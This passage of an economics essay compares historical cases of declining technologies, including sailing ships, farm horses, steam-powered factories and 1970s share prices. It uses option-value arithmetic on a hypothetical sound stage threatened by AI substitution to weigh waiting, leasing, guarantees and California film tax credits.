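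North American wooden shipbuilding survived alongside British metal shipbuilding for decades before it practically disappeared (Harley 1973, *On the Persistence of Old Techniques*). In a later chapter, Harley traces its survival to wages. British improvements and cheaper iron cut the price of sailing ships by about a third in the 30 years after 1860, and builders in Canada and Maine could match that price only by paying less than other industries. Shipyard wages in Maine were about the same in 1880 as in 1850, while wages in Britain and the rest of the United States had risen by half. Young people began to move away, and in the 1880s Canadian builders gave up on the world market. The slow decline therefore shifted some of the loss from owners to workers who had few other jobs to go to.

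### Whether a threat attracts investment

Many writers on innovation give a more optimistic account of sail, in which the threat from steam spurred shipbuilders to improve it. De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2021), in *The “Sailing-ship Effect” as a Technological Principle*, define this effect as a deliberate search for improvements to an old technology when a new one appears, and defend it as a tool of analysis. If the effect were common, we might expect an industry exposed to AI to invest more in its conventional assets.

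The evidence for the sailing ship effect, in which competition from a new technology prompts improvements to the old one, is poor. *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition* (Howells, 2002) re-examined two supposed examples and found the effect in neither. *The “sailing ship effect”* (Mendonça, 2013) found that it was missing even from the case that gave it its name, because builders modernised the sailing ship before steam became an effective competitor.

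Damásio and Mendonça (2022) partly reopen the question in *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time*, which compares the average size of British sailing ships and steamers each year from 1865 to 1914. An ordinary linear test found no link between the two, but a test that allows for non-linear links found that changes in the size of sailing ships followed changes in the size of steamers, and not the reverse. This doesn't show that builders were responding to competition from steam. As steamers took over the short routes, owners would have scrapped or sold their small sailing ships first, which raises the average size of the rest without any new investment. Metal hulls also benefited both kinds of ship, which may explain some of the pattern.

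The Austrian chemist Carl Auer von Welsbach invented the Welsbach mantle used in British gas lighting, and the gas companies were his customers, so it may not be the better example it appears to be.

### Steam-powered factories

A factory of the 1880s had one large steam engine, which turned a shaft that ran the length of the building. Belts connected the shaft to each machine. When owners bought electric motors, they usually replaced the engine with one and kept the shafts and belts. Giving each machine its own motor brought larger gains, because the owner could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put them in a lighter, single-storey building. To get those gains, an owner usually had to build a new factory.

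American manufacturing took about fifty years to switch from steam to electricity. The switch began in the 1890s, electricity overtook steam around 1920, and the change was complete only in the 1940s. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, gave these dates to a US Senate committee in Rinehart (2026), *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*. He quotes the economic historian Paul David, who wrote in 1990 that the electric factory gained no real momentum until after 1914–17. David argued that owners had no reason to scrap steam-powered factories that still worked. Industries that were growing quickly, and had to build new factories anyway, electrified first.

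A hypothetical factory illustrates Harley's reasoning about ships. Suppose that a steam-powered factory makes a product at a cost of 100, of which 67 is wages, fuel and materials and 33 is the building and machines. A new electric factory makes it for 80, and competition brings the price down to 80. Nobody will build another steam-powered factory, because its product would cost 100 and sell for 80. But an existing one still earns 13 more than its running costs, so its owner keeps it open until it needs expensive repairs.

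In this example, a new method that saves only 20% immediately stops investment in the old type of factory. Existing factories lose about 60% of their value, as their income falls from 33 to 13, but they keep producing for years. If AI tools made filming 20% cheaper without a stage, the same could happen to stages, with existing ones staying busy while nobody pays to build new ones.

Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe added the value of experience in a 2007 article. In their model, a factory gets better at using its own technology over many years, and a new factory with a better design starts with little of this knowledge. This gives owners a further reason to keep old factories and investors less reason to build new ones. With the speed of learning taken from data on American factories, the model reproduces the slow spread of electricity. But Atkeson and Kehoe concluded that other transitions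 will be this slow only if firms have built up a great deal of knowledge about the old technology before the new one arrives. Film crews and studios have such knowledge, while a two-year-old AI production company has built up very little.

### Share prices in 1973–74

Some economists think something similar happened to most of the American economy at once. US share prices fell by almost half between January 1973 and late 1974. The total value of American shares fell from more than 100% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1972 to 45% in 1974. It stayed near that level for about a decade, then rose to more than 200% of GDP by 2000.

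Jeremy Greenwood and Boyan Jovanovic argued in 1999 that share prices fell in the 1970s because investors had realised what computers would do to existing firms. Intel had released the first commercial microprocessor in 1971. In their account, many established firms would fail to adapt, and the firms that would eventually profit didn't yet exist or hadn't yet sold shares to the public. Share prices therefore reflected the losses immediately and the gains only years later, when the new firms listed. Bart Hobijn and Jovanovic supported this in 2001 with evidence that share prices had fallen most in the industries that later invested most heavily in information technology. A rival explanation was the oil price, which roughly quadrupled after October 1973, but the industries that used the most energy hadn't lost the most.

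A fall of that size is hard to explain by a distant threat. If a firm's profits are steady and the discount rate is 8%, its value halves only if investors expect all of its profits to end in nine years. If they had expected profits to grow by 4% a year, the end would have to come in about 18 years. In either case, investors would have to expect this of the average listed firm, not just of firms such as typewriter makers.

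Adrian Peralta-Alva objected more directly in 2007 that news that existing capital would soon be obsolete should have cut investment sharply, as well as share prices. The size of the cut can be estimated with the tools from earlier sections. At a discount rate of 8%, a hazard rate of 8% a year would halve the value of a firm with steady profits. For equipment that wears out at 15% a year, the yearly income needed to break even would then rise from 23% of its cost to 31%. If the elasticity of demand is 1, firms would want 26% less equipment and should buy none for two years. For buildings that wear out at 5% a year, the required income would rise from 13% to 21%, and building should stop for almost ten years. If profits were growing by 4% a year, a hazard rate of about 4% would halve the firm's value, and the pauses would last about one year for equipment and five years for buildings.

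Business investment, adjusted for inflation, fell by about a tenth in 1975, during a severe recession, but passed its 1974 level in 1977.

High inflation, oil and the recession probably explain more of the fall in share prices in the 1970s than the microprocessor does. Defenders of the computer theory can reply that an old firm's shares may lose value while the economy goes on investing, because a new firm that takes its customers can also buy its offices and trucks. But after 1974 the market value of American companies was below the cost of replacing their buildings and equipment, so the loss was too large to consist only of reputation and know-how. When horses became obsolete, their price and the number of colts fell together, whereas in the 1970s share prices fell without a similar fall in investment.

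### Asset life and the speed of decline

| Case | Threat became known | What fell, and by how much | Length | Life of the asset | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm horses, US | About 1917 | Licensed studs, by over two-thirds; colts, to half the replacement level by 1931 | A decade for studs, over 40 years for working animals | About 15 years | Exit, as horse prices fell |
| Sailing ships | 1850s | New ships, on short routes first and the longest last | About 40 years | About 20 years | Exit, route by route |
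| Steam-powered factories, US | 1890s | Steam's lead over electricity, gone by about 1920 | About 50 years | Decades | Owners used up what they had paid for |
| Listed firms, US | 1973, in theory | Share values, from over 100% of GDP to 45%; investment, by about a tenth | A decade for shares, two years for investment | Mixed | Disputed |

In these cases, new investment sometimes stopped suddenly, but use of the old asset never did. This is largely because the assets last a long time. If use of an asset shrinks by $g$ a year and the asset wears out at rate $\delta$, owners need to replace only $\delta - g$ of the stock each year, so investment falls by a share $g/\delta$ of its normal level.

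| Yearly fall in use | Buildings, δ = 5% | Equipment, δ = 15% | Software, δ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −20% | −7% | −3% |
| 2.5% | −50% | −17% | −8% |
| 5% | −100% | −33% | −17% |

Horses fit this pattern. They wore out at about 7% a year, so breeders who expected the herd to shrink by 3–4% a year were right to halve the number of colts. In 1931, the number of colts had collapsed, but the number of horses at work was declining only gradually.

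For film, this weakens one possible sign of a freeze. A freeze should reduce investment most in long-lived assets, but a slow, permanent loss of work has the same effect. If stages permanently lost 2.5% of their bookings every year, construction would halve while software spending barely changed, even if every owner had foreseen the decline exactly.

Waiting for information explains little of what happened to horses, ships or steam-powered factories. Breeders and shipowners kept investing where it was still profitable and stopped where it wasn't. Owners of old factories had no intention of building another steam-powered one, so they weren't putting off a decision about steam. Most of the delay was in adopting the new technology, among farmers who expected better tractors and manufacturers whose old buildings still worked. Even this delay is best explained without uncertainty. The farmers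 in Manuelli and Seshadri's model know the future, and a manufacturer with a sound building had a reason to keep it even if electricity was certain to succeed.

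## Choosing a response, for firms and for governments

Horse breeders were right to stop investing, but car makers that cut spending on combustion engines had to resume it. A company that can't yet tell which case it resembles has options besides building everything or doing nothing. The table applies some of these options to the sound stage from the opening example, which costs 100 and faces a 40% chance of AI substitution in a year's time.

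| Response | Terms assumed | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | As before | 8.3 |
| Wait a year | The site stays available | 27.8 |
| Build in two halves | 55 each, the second only if AI stalls | 10.3 |
| Lease a stage for a year, then decide | Rent of 11, sublet to film-makers for 12 | 28.7 |
| Build for a second use | Costs 108, worth 75 as a warehouse after substitution | 14.2 |
| Pre-sell the stage and build now | One tenant pays 12 a year for ten years, whatever happens | 29.2 |
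| Buy the land, build later | Land is 20 of the 100 and halves in price after substitution | 22.6 |

### Acting without committing everything

**Building in stages.** If two halves cost no more than one whole, building in stages would be worth 18.1, midway between building now and waiting, because the company would invest half the money now and hold back the rest. Splitting the project therefore helps mainly when the company can't wait, for example because its permit lapses unless work starts this year. Here, splitting costs 10 extra and lets the company decide later whether to build the second half.

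Kort, Murto and Pawlina, in *Uncertainty and Stepwise Investment*, asked how much extra a firm should pay to build in steps if it learns nothing from the first step but can choose the date of each. They found that greater uncertainty makes a single large investment more attractive relative to building in steps, contrary to the usual intuition about flexibility. Volatile income tends to move sooner from the level that justifies the first step to the level that justifies the second, so the firm gains less from choosing the two dates separately. Suppose that the first half of a project would bring in 60% of the income and the second half 40%. At a discount rate of 8%, their formulas imply that the firm should pay up to 8.3% more to build in steps if volatility is 10%, but only 3.3% more if it is 40%. Chronopoulos and co-authors later showed that the result depends on the project's size being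 fixed. If the firm can also choose how much capacity to install, building in steps is always better.

Steps that produce information are more valuable. In one version of Pindyck's widget example, the firm must build this year or never, and the factory costs $1,200. Building without knowing next year's price loses $100 on average. If the firm can learn that price through $50 of market research and builds only when the news is good, it gains $150 on average.

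**Leasing.** A one-year lease keeps the option to build, so it is better than waiting whenever the rent is below 12. Landlords with empty stages may well accept such a rent, but in a tight market they would want much more to take on the risk. A long lease does not have this advantage, because the company keeps paying rent after substitution has cut the income to 3. At a rent of 11, a five-year lease loses the company 7.0 on average.

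**Designing for a second use.** Spending the extra 8 in the table raises the building's value after substitution from 37.5 to 75. That increase is worth 13.9 today, so the adaptable design is worth paying for if a company has to build now. But building now would be as good as waiting only if the adaptable building were worth about 112 as a warehouse, which is more than it cost. The design also doesn't help if the second use depends on the same news as the first, as it would for a stage that could only become another kind of film studio.

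If the company pre-sells the stage's capacity, it needs a contract of at least ten years to justify building now. With nine years the stage would be worth 27.5, slightly less than waiting. Even with ten, waiting is better if the rent falls below 11.8. The contract moves the risk to the tenant, who stands to lose 20.8 on average by paying much more for the space than it is worth. Only a tenant that is sure it will need the stage would sign, and the contract protects the owner only if that tenant survives substitution.

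California's tax credit for films shot on new stages required a similar commitment. The producer had to own more than half of the stage or hold a contract or lease of at least ten years. An amended version of the 2025 bill that enlarged the state's film credit proposed dropping this condition (California Legislature, 2025).

**Sharing the risk.** A partner who pays half the cost and takes half the income halves the value of building now to 4.2 and the value of waiting to 13.9, so delay is as attractive as before. The timing changes only if the partner takes a larger share of the loss than of the gain. A partner does help a company that lacks money or doesn't want to put so much into one building, though a partner from the same industry may be in trouble at the same time. The company also gives up sole control over when to stop.

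**Buying the land first** secures the right to build later, as an offshore lease does for an oil company. Buying now costs 5.2 more than waiting for a site that is sure to stay available, with 1.5 for interest and 3.7 for the possible fall in the land's price. The extra cost is worth paying if the company would otherwise have more than a 19% chance of losing the lot. Buying early wastes money where similar lots are plentiful, and it fails if the permit expires before the news arrives.

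### Writing down what would end the wait

A company that puts a project on hold should record what news would lead it to build, what news would lead it to sell, and a deadline for deciding if neither arrives. Suppose the company owns the lot on the terms in the table and expects to learn within a year whether substitution will occur. It should build if the chance of substitution falls below 11%, sell if it rises above 81%, and hold in between. The lower limit is above the 6.4% for a company without land because an owner still bears the fall in the land's price while waiting.

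Nobody can observe that chance directly, so the rule has to use things the company can check. A studio owner might decide to build once nearby stages have been over 90% full for a year, provided that series made without stages are still under 5% of new orders, and to sell if that share passes 30%. If neither had happened by the end of 2029, the owner would decide assuming that no clearer news was coming. The right numbers depend on the project, but a deadline matters in every case. In the stage example, waiting six years for an answer is worse than building without it.

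Without such a rule, waiting can continue after the reason for it is gone. Once good news arrives, each further year of delay costs 4% of the investment, or $32 million on an $800 million project with the same returns. Tyler Perry's announcement gave no condition or date for ending the wait.

### Whether the freeze needs a remedy

A government should first ask whether a firm's waiting makes anyone else worse off. In the stage example it does not, because delay is efficient. A policy that gets the stage built now wastes 19.4.

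The case for government action is stronger when firms are waiting to learn from one another. Suppose a trial production with a new AI system costs a studio 5 more than its usual method, and the results would be worth 1 to each of ten studios, including the one that runs it. No studio would run the trial on its own, although together they would gain 5. A grant of slightly more than 4, on condition that the studio publishes its costs and results, would get the trial done. Pindyck mentions that oil companies made a similar argument, saying that governments should help pay for demonstration plants to find out what synthetic fuel would cost. The companies had an obvious interest in saying so, and public money is justified only if they must publish what they learn.

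Skills that disappear for good are the other reason to act. Suppose that set builders leave the trade during the pause, and that if AI stalls, other film businesses will have to spend $L$ for each postponed stage to replace them. The company ignores this cost because others bear it. Building now is better for the industry as a whole only if

$$\frac{0.6 \times L}{1.08} > 19.4, \qquad \text{or} \qquad L > 35$$

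If $L$ is 20, the expected loss of skills is 11.1, so paying 19.4 to prevent it is not worthwhile. Paying the set builders to stay for a year would be worthwhile if it cost less than 11.1. California has moved a little in this direction. *California Adds Post-Production Tax Credit for Film & TV Industry* (Alin, 2026) describes a new credit for editing, sound, music and visual effects, which supports skilled work without paying for buildings. The credit will also support work that companies would have done anyway.

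### What it costs to get the stage built now

Suppose that a government has decided to end the delay. If it offers a grant $S$ only to companies that build before the news arrives, the grant must make up the whole difference between building and waiting:

$$8.3 + S \geq 27.8, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S \geq 19.4$$

If the grant stays available, a company that waits can collect it next year, provided AI stalls and it builds. The condition becomes

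$$8.3 + S \geq \frac{0.6 \times (50 + S)}{1.08}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S \geq 43.75$$

Of the 43.75, 19.4 covers the loss from building early and 24.3 is a gift to the company. A smaller open-ended grant is even worse value. With a grant of 20, the company waits as before and collects the money only if AI stalls, when it would have built without help. The expected cost is 0.6 × 20 / 1.08 = 11.1, with no effect on the company's decision.

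The government could instead promise to buy the stage for 90 at the end of the first year if substitution comes. Building now is then worth

$$\frac{12 + 0.6 \times 150 + 0.4 \times 90}{1.08} - 100 = 27.8$$

which equals the value of waiting. The government would pay 90 for a stage worth 37.5, so its expected cost is

$$\frac{0.4 \times (90 - 37.5)}{1.08} = 19.4$$

The guarantee pays out only if substitution happens. It can also stay open at no extra cost, because nobody would spend 100 on a stage after substitution to sell it for 90. This follows from the bad news principle, since the guarantee improves only the bad outcome.

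The guarantee is risky because one video model could trigger every promise in the same year. A government that had covered ten stages would then owe 900 for buildings worth 375. It would also need a way to tell AI substitution from other causes of empty stages. The strikes and streaming cuts of 2023, for example, would have triggered a guarantee that covered any fall in bookings.

### What film incentives have done

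Most film incentives go to film-makers rather than stage builders. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises state lawmakers on spending, estimated in *The 2023-24 Budget* (2023) that the state's film credit changes the location of 25–75% of the productions that receive it. At those rates, a state that gives each production $10 million spends about $13–40 million for each one it attracts. The office also reported that each $1 of credit returned $0.20–0.50 in state revenue.

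In July 2025 California raised the yearly limit on its film tax credits from $330 million to $750 million. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2025) had advised that this would bring in more filming, but with sizeable windfalls to productions that would have filmed there anyway, and found only weak evidence that it would help the state's economy overall. In its first year the larger programme chose 170 projects with $6.6 billion of planned spending, according to the governor's business office, GO-Biz (2026). If the 25–75% range still holds, between $1.7 billion and $5 billion of that would have gone elsewhere without the credits.

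The location figures for Los Angeles show the same difficulty. Days of filming with the credit rose from 242 to 505 between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to MyNewsLA's *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* (2026). For television dramas they rose from 112 to 244, but drama filming without the credit fell from 433 days to 250. Some of the dramas without the credit may have left or ended, and others may have started receiving it for filming they would have done anyway. Filming of commercials, which don't qualify, fell 16%.

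Studies of other states also find that film incentives move some production without building an industry. *Do Tax Incentives Affect Business Location and Economic Development?* (Button, 2019) compares states that introduced incentives with states that didn't. IZA's *Tax incentives for filming do not bolster local economies* reports that the average adopting state gained 0.5 to 1.5 television series a year, but no additional feature films and no meaningful number of jobs or businesses. Rickman and Wang (2023), who also studied the effects of repealing incentives, describe the overall evidence as mixed.

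California's larger credit has brought tenants back to some stages, as CoStar reported, but it would do little to get a waiting company to build. If AI stalls, a company that waits a year will also benefit from the subsidised tenants, so only the first year's extra rent is a reason to build now. The credit would have to raise that year's rent from 12 to 33. A payment that continued after substitution would need to be only 3.5 a year, but it would have to last for ever, making it worth 43.75 today, the same as the open-ended grant.

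California also has $150 million for productions that use new or renovated stages. The California Film Commission's *Soundstage Filming Tax Credit Program* offers them credits worth 20% or 25% of their qualifying spending until the end of 2031. The fixed sum acts as a mild deadline, because the money may run out before a company that builds late can benefit.

The best evidence on subsidies under uncertainty comes from outside film. *Investment responses to tax policy under uncertainty* (Guceri and Albinowski, 2021) compares two very similar Polish investment subsidies introduced two years apart, the first in calm conditions and the second when uncertainty was very high. The first raised average investment strongly. Firms sheltered from the uncertainty also responded strongly to the second, but exposed firms responded much less. Exposed firms may also have had worse prospects or less cash,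 but the pattern is what the stage example predicts for a subsidy too small to outweigh the value of waiting.

### Settling the question sooner

Governments can add to the uncertainty. In the opening example, the company with a guaranteed income had no reason to delay, but it would have one if it thought there was an even chance of a grant of more than 8 for stages built next year. Stokey (2013), in *Wait-and-See*, found the same effect in a model where firms are unsure about a single change in tax policy. The firms stop investing until the government decides, then carry out the postponed projects in a temporary boom.

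A promised tax credit can also become uncertain. According to LAist's *Saving Hollywood?* (2026), a new cap on California's business tax credits limited studios' access to the film credit in 2026, and lawmakers then had to exempt independent productions from the cap. Pindyck argues that stability and credibility may encourage investment more than tax incentives, which may need to be very large to have much effect when uncertainty is high.

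Courts can shorten the wait by deciding sooner whether AI companies may train on films without permission and who owns what the models produce. The option to wait is worth 23.8 if the stage company expects its answer in three years and 27.8 if it expects the answer in one year. Bringing the ruling forward by two years is worth 4.0 per stage, and unlike a grant it doesn't push anyone into building too early. But a ruling settles only the legal question. If it moved the chance of substitution from 40% to either 20% or 60%, the company would still wait either way, provided it expected more news within a year.

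A union contract can settle the threat or only delay it. The contracts that ended the 2023 strikes ran only until 2026. Suppose a contract protects filming on stages for its whole term, and the 40% risk returns when it expires. To be worth building on the day of signing, a stage would have to earn 15.7 under a three-year contract but only 12 under a six-year one. The unions and studios might reasonably refuse a longer contract, though, because AI may make its terms obsolete while both sides are still bound by them.

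Disclosure would help most with questions that only film-makers can answer, such as how many shooting days an AI system saves. California already requires companies that receive its film tax credit to report on their workforce plans. It could also ask them how much they used AI and how many days they spent on sound stages, and publish the totals. Studios would object to revealing their costs to rivals, which is a reason to publish averages and to pay for the trials that reveal the most.

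### Paying for stages that nobody needs

Subsidising ten stages would not spread a government's risk, because the same technology threatens all of them. In the example, there is a 40% chance that ten stages costing 1,000 will be worth 375 a year later. The builders would keep their grants, and taxpayers would bear the loss.

New stages can also be surplus even if AI has no effect on demand. If the 62% occupancy of the large Los Angeles studios applied to all 8.3 million square feet in the county, another million square feet would reduce it to about 55%, unless the new stages attracted filming from elsewhere. Other places are trying to attract the same filming. TheWrap's *US Finally Stems the Bleeding in Film Production* (2026) reports that the United States is losing less production to other countries, but that companies are approving fewer expensive productions worldwide. Several governments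 could each build for a recovery that only one of them will get, and owners of the empty stages would then have a strong reason to ask for more incentives.

The Legislative Analyst's Office suggested that California set explicit targets for its share of the film industry before enlarging the tax credit again. A similar test would be to withhold support for new stages until existing ones are at least 90% full.
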